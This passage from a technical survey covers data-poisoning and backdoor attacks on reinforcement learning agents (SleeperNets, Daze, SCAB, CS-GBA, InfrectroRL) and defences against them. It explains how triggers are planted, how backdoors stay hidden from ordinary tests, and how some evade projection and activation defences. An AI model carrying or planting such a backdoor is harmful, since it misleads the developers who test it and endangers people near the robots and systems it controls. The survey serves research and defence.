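In Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state environment, altering rewards could impose the target policy with any margin, but altering transitions failed for margins above 0.85. Transition attacks are also harder to calculate, because changing where actions lead changes how often the agent visits every state. With 100 states, finding a good reward attack took about 0.8 seconds and finding a good transition attack took 157 seconds. Leaving the target actions unaltered, which also limits how much an online attacker has to change, made the transition problem convex and cut its time to 1.2 seconds.

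### When rewards have limits

Ma and colleagues' guarantee that an attacker can impose any policy depends on the attacker being free to set any reward. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1 and can interfere only when the agent departs from the target policy. In some environments, this attacker cannot impose the target policy by falsifying rewards alone or by swapping actions alone.

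For example, suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. The target action on the first step gives 0.1 and leads to a poor state, where the target action gives another 0.1. The alternative leads to a good state, where the target action gives 0.9. The attacker can cut the alternative's immediate reward to 0, but no lower, so the agent still expects 0.9 from the alternative and only 0.2 from the target policy. The attacker could solve this by falsifying the 0.9, but the rule forbids altering rewards for target actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead let their attacker alter any reward in states that the target policy never visits, which would make this example attackable. Their test gave a margin of −0.1 on the original two-step example from the earlier paper, so that example is robust under either rule.

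Swapping actions fails for a different reason. If the attacker carries out the target action B whenever the agent chooses A, the two only look equally good, and the rule forbids interfering when the agent chooses B. The attacker therefore needs a third action that is worse than B, and none exists if B is already the worst action available.

Combining the two methods always works in this setting. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Departing from the policy then never leads to a better state and always gives a worse immediate reward. In the two-action example, A appears to give 0 and B gives 0.6. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. Against learners whose losses grow in proportion to √T, the attack's total interference grows at the same rate, ignoring logarithmic terms. No attack can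 do substantially better against all such learners, because at least one corruption-robust algorithm keeps learning when the total interference grows more slowly than this.

The amount of tampering needed also depends on the smallest reward that the target policy earns anywhere. If a target action gives only 0.01, an alternative with a false reward of 0 looks barely worse, and the agent may take much longer to abandon that alternative. The attacker must also control both actions and rewards, which is a lot to assume for a single intruder.

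### Attacking without knowing the environment

The combined attack doesn't need to know the environment because it uses the same simple rule everywhere. Attackers with less control usually have to learn about the environment during the attack. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker only swaps actions, yet does nearly as well as one who knows the environment from the start. But the theory covers only small problems whose states can be listed in a table, and it restricts the choice of target policy. Outside those restrictions, the amount of tampering may grow in proportion to training time, or the attack may fail.

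Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the features but not the weights or transitions. This attacker first makes the agent follow the target policy, uses the resulting data to estimate how much worse the other actions must look, and then switches to a fixed set of penalties. The guaranteed upper bound on attack cost grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes raise the bound about 32-fold. The guarantee relies on many conditions, including a particular kind of learner. Failing to compute a workable attack doesn't prove that the environment is robust.

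#### Choosing when to strike

None of these guarantees covers an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* presents VA2C-P, an attack on such agents.

To decide when to attack, the attacker keeps a copy of the agent's policy and calculates the next update with and without poison. If the two resulting policies differ by more than they did at most earlier updates, the attacker uses some of the budget. To decide how to attack, the attacker trains a separate neural network to estimate the value of the agent's actions from the true data. The agent's own estimates become unreliable under attack, but the attacker sees the data before altering it and so knows which changes will do harm.

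The paper tested VA2C-P with four learning algorithms on tasks from pole balancing to simulated running robots. The attack reduced rewards more than random poisoning, which sometimes even helped the agent learn. In almost all cases, choosing when to attack worked better than attacking at random times. VA2C-P could also impose a target policy in two tasks, but the target was simply to go right all the time, which is much less demanding than a skilled task of the attacker's choosing. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker couldn't see the agent's policy and had to imitate it, but the attacker still knew the agent's learning algorithm.

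#### Using a made-up reward rule

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* also removes that assumption, because its attacker only has to make up a false reward rule. It tests two such rules, both built from a randomly generated policy.

The action evasion attack penalises the agent for taking the random policy's action in each state. This can ruin performance in a maze with a single route to the exit, because the penalised direction is probably the right one at some junction. In an open field, the agent can take another route. The action inducing attack instead penalises every action except those close to the random policy's, so the agent learns to behave randomly. In both attacks, the agent soon learns to avoid the penalties. If it still takes penalised actions on 3% of steps, the attacker has to alter only 3% of the rewards.

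The paper compares these attacks with one that changes rewards at random steps, whatever the agent does. That attack usually had little effect, because it lowers the apparent value of all actions equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

The tests covered eight simulated tasks and six learning algorithms, with the attacker altering between 0.5% and 20% of steps. The measure of each attack was the best policy the agent found at any point in training, a demanding standard because a single good policy counts as a failure for the attacker. At least one of the two attacks worked well in most cases, though neither was consistently better. Action evasion did much more damage to an agent learning Half-Cheetah with the DDPG algorithm, while action inducing did more in MountainCar with a version of deep Q-learning. Some attacks failed, including against an agent learning to land a simulated spacecraft.

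These attacks altered only a small share of steps, which makes them look subtler than they are. Each change was larger than the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. A separate limit kept the total change in each episode below the difference between the best and worst returns.

The paper says that its attacks can't impose a chosen target policy. But its action inducing attack has the same form as lowering A's reward in the two-action example, except that the attacker picks the policy at random. Xu and Singh went on to publish an attack with a chosen target policy in 2025, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used as a baseline. Its success is measured by how close the agent's actions are to the target policy's on average, so the attack can score well even if the agent doesn't follow the target policy in some states.

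## Backdoors, and attempts to find them

A developer who tests an agent after an ordinary poisoning attack has a good chance of noticing that it behaves badly. A backdoor attacker wants the agent to pass those tests and misbehave only when the trigger appears.

Rathbun and colleagues state this as two aims in their work on the SleeperNets attack. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the poisoned policy and π a policy trained without tampering. V(s) is the expected return from state s in the real environment.

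- Attack success: make the probability that π⁺ takes a⁺ in δ(s), averaged over all states, as high as possible.
- Stealth: make the difference |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)|, averaged over states without the trigger, as small as possible.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds that the trigger must have almost no effect on a clean policy. A patch that hid the ball in Pong, for example, would make any agent play badly, poisoned or not.

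An ordinary performance test runs the agent without the trigger and averages its return. The attacker has kept that return normal, so running more episodes of this kind does not reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can choose a trigger that will never turn up in a test by accident. In one of Rathbun and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car detects nearby objects with a ring of 16 sensors, and the trigger is a reading that shows vases on all four sides of the car. The environment contains only one vase, so no test drive can produce that reading.

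### Why fixed reward changes can fail

Kiourti and colleagues' attack adds a small patch to a few of the video frames that an agent sees during training. On those frames, the attacker changes the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and to −1 if it doesn't. The penalty is as important as the bonus because the learning algorithm reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the average for that state. If every action gave +1 when the patch appeared, the average would also be +1, and no action would have an advantage.

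In tests on six Atari games, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the backdoor. The agents played badly when the patch was present and normally otherwise. The attack worked even when the attacker could change only the frames and rewards, as the supplier of a tampered environment could. It also worked when the attacker could override the agent's actions as well, as a company hired to do the training could.

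Rathbun and colleagues proved that fixed rewards of +c and −c can't work in every task, however large c is and however much of the data the attacker poisons. They gave two small decision problems, one where the attack fails to impose the target action and one where it fails to stay hidden.

In the problem where the target action fails, the agent is in a state called Start and the trigger is showing. The target action gives a reward of +c and nothing afterwards. The alternative gives −c but leads to a state called Survive, where, in the proof, the agent receives +c on every later step. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 8, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues say that this happens whenever γ is above 0.5. Their sum doesn't discount the first reward in Survive. Discounting it raises the threshold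 to two-thirds, which is still well below typical values such as 0.99.

In the problem where stealth fails, the agent can reach a goal by a fast route that passes through one state or a slow route that passes through two. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Without an attacker, the fast route is worth 0.90 and the slow route 0.86. Now suppose the attacker shows the trigger in 10% of states and adds 1 to the reward there if the agent takes the target action. This adds an average reward of 0.1 at each state along the way, which raises the fast route's value to 1.00 and the slow route's to 1.04. The agent learns to take the slow route, even when there is no trigger, because it expects to collect more of the attacker's rewards.

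The slow route has the higher return whenever βc is greater than (1 − γ) times the reward at the goal, where β is the share of states with the trigger. With β = 0.5%, c = 40, γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, βc is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.01. An attacker who uses large rewards can therefore spoil the agent's normal behaviour by poisoning very little data.

#### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets avoids both problems by changing the reward by a different amount each time. When the trigger is present, the attacker sets the reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of whatever comes next. In the Survive example, the future is worth 9, so the alternative gets a reward of −9 and is worth 0 overall, while the target action is worth 1. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before, so that reaching a state is worth the same with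 or without the trigger. The agent then has no reason to take the slow route to seek out triggers.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for the altered rewards only if it always takes the target action when the trigger appears and is otherwise optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. In practice, an outer-loop attacker estimates these values from the rest of the finished episode. The proof also applies only to optimal policies, which training a neural network may not produce.

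The table compares SleeperNets with the version of TrojDRL that doesn't override actions. Success is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, and return is a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earned, capped at 100%. The budget is the largest share of observations that the attacker could poison.

| Task | Budget | Success: SleeperNets | Success: TrojDRL | Return: SleeperNets | Return: TrojDRL |
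|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Robot car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

Fixed rewards worked well in the two Atari games, where earlier researchers had tested them, but much less well in the three driving tasks. In car racing, TrojDRL kept 96.2% of the normal return with smaller rewards, but its success rate then fell to 18.1%. SleeperNets also succeeded only about 23% of the time in car racing when Rathbun and colleagues switched off the part that cancels future rewards. That supports their explanation, at least for car racing. In Breakout, SleeperNets reached 100% success without that part.

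These results are averages over three training runs, using the best of several settings for each attack. A real attacker who couldn't tune the attack in advance might do worse. The returns are also noisy. The robot car's 96.5% has a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points, so a developer looking at a single agent could not tell whether a small loss was due to chance.

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in SleeperNets, which is that its changes to the reward can become arbitrarily large. In the Survive example, the altered reward is −9 instead of −1, and with γ = 0.99 it would be −99. A developer who checks for extreme rewards might notice.

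### Backdoors without access to rewards

#### A malicious simulator

In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards. Their attack, Daze, uses the malicious simulator described earlier, which makes the agent act at random for a few steps if the agent ignores the trigger.

Suppose the light is off in the two-action example, so A gives 1.0 and B gives 0.6. The simulator shows the white square, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B. If the agent chooses B, the simulator removes the square and lets it choose again, as if nothing had happened. If the agent chooses A, the simulator picks the agent's actions at random for the next five steps. Random choices give 0.8 on average, so the agent loses 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. All of these rewards are genuine, and the agent learns to choose B when it sees the square.

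During training, the agent incurs no penalty for choosing the target action when the trigger appears, because the simulator never carries out that action. The action takes effect only after deployment, when, for example, the trigger can make a robot accelerate.

Daze has a guarantee like that of SleeperNets: any policy optimal in the malicious simulator obeys the trigger and is also optimal for the real task. The main assumption is that acting at random is never part of the best policy. If A and B both gave 0.6, the punishment would not reduce the agent's reward, so training would not teach it to obey. Few useful tasks have equally good actions in every state, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that the attack should still work if random actions are harmful in some later state that the agent may reach.

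Daze was tested on three simulated robots with the trigger in 1% of steps, on four Atari games with the trigger in 0.3%, and on two tasks designed for real robots. For tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint, an attack counted as successful if every part of the action was within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Success | Return with Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
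| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball to a table | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

In the four Atari games, SleeperNets did slightly better than Daze, with 100% success in each. On the three simulated robots, Daze did far better, and SleeperNets never exceeded 7.5%. But SleeperNets was designed for a fixed list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted it themselves for this comparison. They suggest that reward poisoning may need a better adaptation for continuous tasks.

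The trigger for the three simulated robots was also unusually convenient, because it was an extra number added to the agent's observations only to signal the trigger's presence. A developer might well question why a simulator had added it. The Atari trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, is more realistic, as are the triggers for the two real-robot tasks, which use depth-camera images.

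Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned policies on real robots, which they believe is the first time anyone has triggered a reinforcement learning backdoor on robotic hardware. A small wheeled robot that normally let another robot pass at the intersection accelerated into a collision when the trigger appeared. A larger robot turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. However, the success rates in the table come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos, photographs, and speed measurements from two runs at the intersection, one with the trigger and one without. This evidence shows that the backdoor can survive the move to a real robot, but not how often it does.

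#### A malicious opponent

In SCAB, a supply-chain backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker also has no control over the environment. The attacker supplies the practice opponent described earlier, which loses on purpose when the victim responds to the trigger. The trigger is the opponent doing nothing for four steps in a row.

Liu and colleagues report that corrupting 3% of the data produced a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return. The peak comes from one game and one type of network. The table gives results for agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The LSTM network can retain information from further back in the game than the CNN, which receives only the last ten frames.

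| Game | Success with CNN | Success with LSTM | LSTM return, no triggers | LSTM return, triggers in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Memory helps the attack because the victim's reward for obeying comes later, when the opponent starts to lose. The attack also works better in Boxing than in Pong because each player's actions affect the other more.

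The 80% fall in return requires the opponent to spend a large part of the match triggering the backdoor. In Boxing, triggers in 5% of steps reduced the victim's return by only 9%. An opponent that stands still for nearly a third of the match would be easy to spot, although a single well-timed trigger could still decide a close game.

The 3% figure is a setting that controls how often the opponent starts the trigger during training. It isn't a share of falsified records, since every move and reward is genuine. At that setting, the attack can sometimes be detected from a drop in the agent's ordinary score. In Pong with a CNN, an unpoisoned agent scored 18.9, while an agent poisoned at 3% scored 15.3 even when nobody used the trigger. At 1%, the score was a normal 18.8 and the attack's success rate was 33.4%, almost the same as at 3%. A developer would notice the lower score only by training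 against a clean opponent for comparison.

SCAB was nearly as successful in Boxing as BackdooRL, which had a 93.6% success rate but requires the attacker to build the victim's policy. SCAB and Daze weaken the objection that only someone with access to the training machine could plant a backdoor, although the attacker still has to persuade the victim to use a particular simulator or opponent.

### Backdoors in recorded data

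An attacker can alter a stored dataset without any contact with the training process, but offline learning algorithms have some accidental protection. An offline agent can't try actions for itself, so it may greatly overestimate the value of an action that hardly appears in the data. To prevent this, many algorithms are conservative, meaning they lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions or avoid them altogether. A conservative algorithm may therefore disregard records an attacker adds in which a bizarre action earns a huge reward.

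*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to get around this. The attacker alters the records that most influence learning and chooses harmful actions that are still close to those in the data. The trigger is a combination of sensor readings that are each normal but don't usually occur together, such as a high speed from one sensor and a low speed from another when the two normally agree.

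Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on recorded data from three simulated walking and running robots. With 5% of the records altered, they report high success rates against conservative algorithms and normal performance when the trigger is absent. SleeperNets succeeded in the six tasks in the earlier table with 0.5% or less of the training data altered. Conservatism may therefore force an attacker to alter more data, but the tasks and algorithms are too different for a direct comparison.

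Zhao and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't touch the victim's training. But the attacker can read the entire dataset and change the state, action and reward in any record. That level of access fits someone who hosts or maintains a dataset better than someone who contributes a few recordings to it.

### Finding a backdoor before or after deployment

Some of these attacks leave signs during training, such as the extreme rewards that could reveal SleeperNets. Daze is harder to detect. Developers often randomize parts of a simulator so that their policies will work in the real world, and a few odd images or random actions look like part of that randomization. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, though they admit that inspection can miss attacks.

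A developer who receives a finished policy has to look for the backdoor in the policy itself. Kiourti and colleagues found in 2019 that defences designed for classifiers did not work well on agents. *Plan2Cleanse* later reported a similar result for Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a classifier's trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. In Breakout, this defence reduced a backdoored agent's normal score from 22.9 to 8.2, while the trigger reduced it only to 16.3.

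#### Removing the trigger from the input

Bharti and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence that filters the policy's observations without changing the policy itself. The developer collects observations known to be clean and finds the directions in which they vary most, which form the "safe subspace". The defence projects every new observation onto this subspace, which removes anything that clean observations don't normally contain.

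Suppose an agent has two sensors that always give the same clean reading, so its clean readings are pairs such as (2, 2) or (7, 7). These pairs all lie on a line, and projecting a pair onto that line replaces both numbers with their average. If a trigger changes (2, 2) to (5, −1), the projection changes it back to (2, 2), so the agent never sees the trigger.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that manage mobile phone networks, gives this limit on how much return the agent can lose compared with the best clean policy:

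L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here L measures how sharply the backdoored policy's behaviour can change when its input changes slightly, and the λ terms measure how much clean observations vary in the directions that the projection discards. The last term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace from a limited number of clean observations.

The guarantee can be very weak for agents that plan far ahead. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L is 1 and the discarded variation is only 0.0001, the first term is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is also 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The number of clean observations needed for a given accuracy grows even faster, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

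The method does much better in practice than the formula suggests. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, eight clean episodes were enough to restore all of the lost performance on one dataset. The tests in *Plan2Cleanse* used 12,000 clean steps and backdoors planted with the SleeperNets method. With the trigger present, the projection raised the agent's score from 0.03 to 0.97 in Pong, where 1 is perfect, and from 16.3 to 21.5 in Breakout.

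All of these results depend on the trigger lying outside the safe subspace. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) makes this explicit by defining a backdoored policy as one that behaves normally in every state a good agent would visit and differently only in other states. But an attacker can choose a trigger inside the safe subspace. If the trigger in the two-sensor example is the reading (9, 9), which is rare but valid, the projection leaves it unchanged. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that such triggers, which look like ordinary observations, get past the defence.

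Zhao and colleagues' trigger is an intermediate case. If it changes (2, 2) to (9, 2), the projection gives (5.5, 5.5). This removes the mismatch that acts as the trigger, but makes both sensor readings wrong.

The defence can also fail if some of the supposedly clean observations contain the trigger, because the calculation may treat it as normal variation and keep it. Rathbun and colleagues argue that a victim of Daze can't get clean data because the simulator is malicious. That is too pessimistic for a robot, since its own sensors can supply clean observations, but collecting thousands of them on a real machine takes much of the time that the simulator was supposed to save.

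#### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks ordinary in the input may still have an unusual effect inside the policy's neural network. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* monitors the network's activations (the outputs of individual neurons) for patterns that don't occur on clean inputs. This addresses the main weakness of the projection method, but the developer needs access to the network's parameters as well as clean data. If the clean data contain the trigger, the activations it causes will look normal too.

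BIRD, a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues, also works on activations, but it changes the policy by removing the neurons that respond to the backdoor. In the *Plan2Cleanse* tests, it restored the score to 0.96 in Pong and 19.9 in Breakout. The repair lowered the Breakout agent's score without the trigger from 22.9 to 19.9, a drop of about 13%. For both BIRD and the projection method, the published scores and standard deviations are the same with and without the trigger. That would be surprising for separate measurements, so small differences between the two methods probably don't mean much.

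Rathbun and colleagues say that their own research from 2025 broke both BIRD and the projection method with triggers designed to evade them.

#### Searching for the trigger and unlearning it

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the agent on clean experience. Liu and colleagues tried this against SCAB in the game Surround. After 128,000 more steps against normal opponents, the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time, down from 83.2%, and still reduced the agent's return from 9.4 to 3.1. Normal opponents rarely produce the trigger, so the agent gets little experience that would teach it to respond differently.

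*PolicyCleanse* (2022) looks for the trigger before retraining the agent. It deals with two-player contests in which the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, as in BackdooRL. The defender trains a new opponent solely to find moves that make the agent do badly. If a sequence makes the agent's performance collapse, the defender retrains the agent to play well against it. The method found no triggers in clean agents. In backdoored agents, it found moves about as damaging as the real trigger, and its retraining worked better than the fine-tuning proposed with BackdooRL.

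The search needs no clean data, but the defender must be able to play many games against the agent and change its parameters. The new opponent also can't learn anything useful until it finds the trigger, or something close to it, by chance. If the trigger activates the backdoor only occasionally, the opponent has very little to learn from.

SHINE, a 2024 method by Yuan and colleagues, reconstructs triggers that appear as patches in an image and retrains the agent to ignore them. It is designed to work in a poisoned environment, without clean data, which would make it one of the few defences suited to an attack like Daze. But *Plan2Cleanse* reports that an attempt to reproduce SHINE's published results failed, despite the use of the official code and several emails with the first author. One failed attempt doesn't prove that SHINE doesn't work, but a developer shouldn't rely on it until someone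 else has confirmed the results.

#### Planning instead of retraining

*Plan2Cleanse* also searches for the trigger, but by planning ahead, as a chess program does. It tries out sequences of opponent moves in a simulator, scores each by how badly the agent does, and explores the most damaging ones further. The defender must be able to run the agent in a simulator, but doesn't need clean data or access to the agent's parameters.

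The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that race against an opponent. The other rows are for an agent that manages a mobile phone network, where the trigger is a pattern of signals from one phone.

| Backdoored agent | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
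| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

*Plan2Cleanse* reported no triggers in clean agents. *PolicyCleanse* did better in its own paper, finding about 80% of the Humanoid triggers, but it used 3,000 episodes. In Ant, random moves found the trigger as often as *PolicyCleanse* did, so that task is a poor test of how well a method searches.

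After deployment, *Plan2Cleanse* overrides the agent's policy if the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger. It simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and chooses the best. In Humanoid, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for *PolicyCleanse*. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. In Ant, *PolicyCleanse* did better, winning 40.3% compared with 31.3% for *Plan2Cleanse*.

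Planning also takes time. Each replacement action in Humanoid or Ant needs about 2,000 simulated steps. The phone network needs a much shorter calculation, which took 26 milliseconds on average, fast enough for that system.

For image triggers, the method covers one square of the screen at a time and checks whether this changes the agent's action. It keeps only the frames in which exactly one square has this effect. This restored the Pong score to 0.99 for a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, but only to 0.75 for a patch of 5 × 5. A faint pattern spread over the whole screen would probably escape detection, because covering a single square would not remove it.

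*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers. Because the search looks for drops in reward, it can also miss a backdoor whose harm the reward doesn't measure. For example, a trading agent that leaks its plans to a competitor when it sees the trigger might lose no reward during the test. The defender can add a rule for such cases, but has to anticipate them first.

The defences differ mainly in what the developer must already have and trust:

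| Defence | Clean data? | Access to parameters? | What else it needs | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes | No | Nothing | The trigger resembles clean observations |
| Activation monitoring | Yes | Yes | Nothing | The clean data contain the trigger |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Further training | The attacker designs the trigger to evade it |
| *PolicyCleanse* | No | Yes | Many games against the agent | The trigger rarely works |
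| SHINE | No | Yes | An environment for retraining | The reconstructed trigger is wrong |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | No | No | A simulator | The search misses the trigger, or the reward doesn't show the harm |

No defence in the table works for a developer who has only the policy. A developer who downloads an agent may have neither clean data nor a simulator. One who trained the agent in a malicious simulator may have data and a simulator but be unable to trust them. Retraining also requires clean software, because a component such as TrojanentRL would plant the backdoor again.

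### Backdoors added after training

A policy can have a backdoor even if nobody tampered with its training. In InfrectroRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker takes a published policy, edits a few of its parameters and uploads the altered version under a similar name. The altered policy meets both of the backdoor attacker's aims, but the attack isn't data poisoning, so checking the training data would not reveal the backdoor.

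Vyas and colleagues found that this attack rivalled the best backdoors planted during training in six Atari games. It also evaded two leading defences designed for deep reinforcement learning.

A developer can detect this kind of tampering by comparing the downloaded file with the publisher's original, but the comparison won't reveal poisoning, because the original already contains the backdoor.

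## Defences that come with a guarantee

An attacker who knows how a backdoor defence works can often design a trigger that gets past it. Some poisoning defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented.

Some of these proofs apply to a learning algorithm and bound how much reward an agent using it can lose when someone tampers with a limited part of its experience. Researchers call such an algorithm corruption-robust. Other proofs, called certificates, apply to a single trained policy. A certificate might show that changing nine or fewer of the recorded trajectories would not have altered the policy's action in a particular state.

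The guarantee for an algorithm holds before anyone collects data, but it usually leaves out constants, so a developer can't use it to predict a score. A certificate gives a number, but the developer has to recompute it for each new policy.

### Online agents that tolerate corruption

The usual measure for a corruption-robust online algorithm is its regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned during training minus the total the agent earned. Both totals use the true rewards, although the agent may see altered ones.

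The theory behind these defences began with bandits. Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they choose the action whose average reward could plausibly be the highest, given the evidence so far. An attacker can exploit this with a few false rewards early in training. In 2018, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed running several learners side by side. Some discard an action after a few poor results, which works well when there is little tampering. Others require more evidence before discarding one, and they correct the faster learners' mistakes.

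Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended this idea to tasks with many states, where an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions in C of the training episodes and the agent doesn't know C. Exploration was the main difficulty, because the bandit method picks at random among the actions it has not yet discarded. If an agent has to make 20 correct choices between two actions to reach a reward, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. The new algorithm therefore combines optimistic exploration with cautious discarding of actions.

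In the worst case, the algorithm's regret grows as C√T + C², where T is the length of training. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a bound in which C no longer multiplies √T, though Lykouris and colleagues note that its method is computationally inefficient. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved √T + C with an efficient algorithm. This matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can have a substantially better worst case.

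The table applies these formulas to a million training episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed a million, and a formula that gives a larger figure guarantees nothing.

| Guarantee | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
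| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms*: √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wei and colleagues: √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The rows use different measures of C. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, while the two later papers add up the sizes of the changes. If an attacker changes the reward by 0.001 in each of a million episodes, C is a million by the first measure and 1,000 by the second.

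Wei and colleagues start from existing algorithms that work well when C is known in advance. Guessing C too high makes an agent overcautious, and guessing too low leaves it unprotected. Their method runs many copies of such an algorithm, each with a different guess, and uses the rewards they earn to work out which guesses are too low.

The two-action example shows why regret has to grow with C. Suppose the light is off, so action A gives 1.0 and action B gives 0.6, and the attacker swaps the two rewards for the first 1,000 steps. This changes each reward by 0.4 per step, for a total of 400. An agent that learns correctly from what it sees will take B during those steps and lose 0.4 each time, also a total of 400.

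#### An attacker who never leaves

These results seem to conflict with the finding that an attacker can impose a policy on a no-regret learner while changing its rewards very little in total. In the earlier example, the attacker lowered the reward by 0.5 whenever the agent took A, for a total change of only 500 over a million steps. With C = 500, the formula √T + C gives a regret of 1,500, yet the agent loses 0.4 on nearly every step, or almost 400,000 in total.

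This is because Wei and colleagues count corruption differently. Their C includes the largest change the attacker has prepared for any action at each step, whether or not the agent takes that action. An attacker who is always ready to lower A's reward by 0.5 therefore has a C of 500,000, not 500. The guarantee still holds, but it offers no protection because it allows a regret of 501,000, which is more than the agent actually loses.

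The guarantee is therefore useful against tampering confined to a small part of training, such as a burst of click fraud. It doesn't help against an attacker who tampers throughout training and penalises the agent whenever it departs from the behaviour the attacker wants.

A separate body of theory lets an adversary set the rewards in every episode, as long as the transitions are genuine. Wei and colleagues say that its guarantees almost match those for fixed rewards. But these guarantees usually compare the agent with the best fixed policy for the rewards it was shown. If the attacker lowers A's reward to 0.5 on every step, an agent that always takes B has no regret by that measure, even though it actually loses 0.4 per step. If the adversary can also change the transitions freely, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero.

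#### Larger problems

The formulas in the table all apply to problems small enough for the agent to list every state. Corruption does more damage in linear problems, where the agent has to generalise from features. Wei and colleagues show that a straightforward extension of standard algorithms can have a regret of about √(CT) when the attacker corrupts C episodes. Their efficient algorithm for linear problems guarantees a similar regret, √((1 + C)T). With C = 100 and a million episodes, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,100 in a small problem. They also give a method that achieves √T + C, but it takes too much computation to be practical. These are worst cases, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found linear environments in which even a standard algorithm resists small amounts of reward poisoning.

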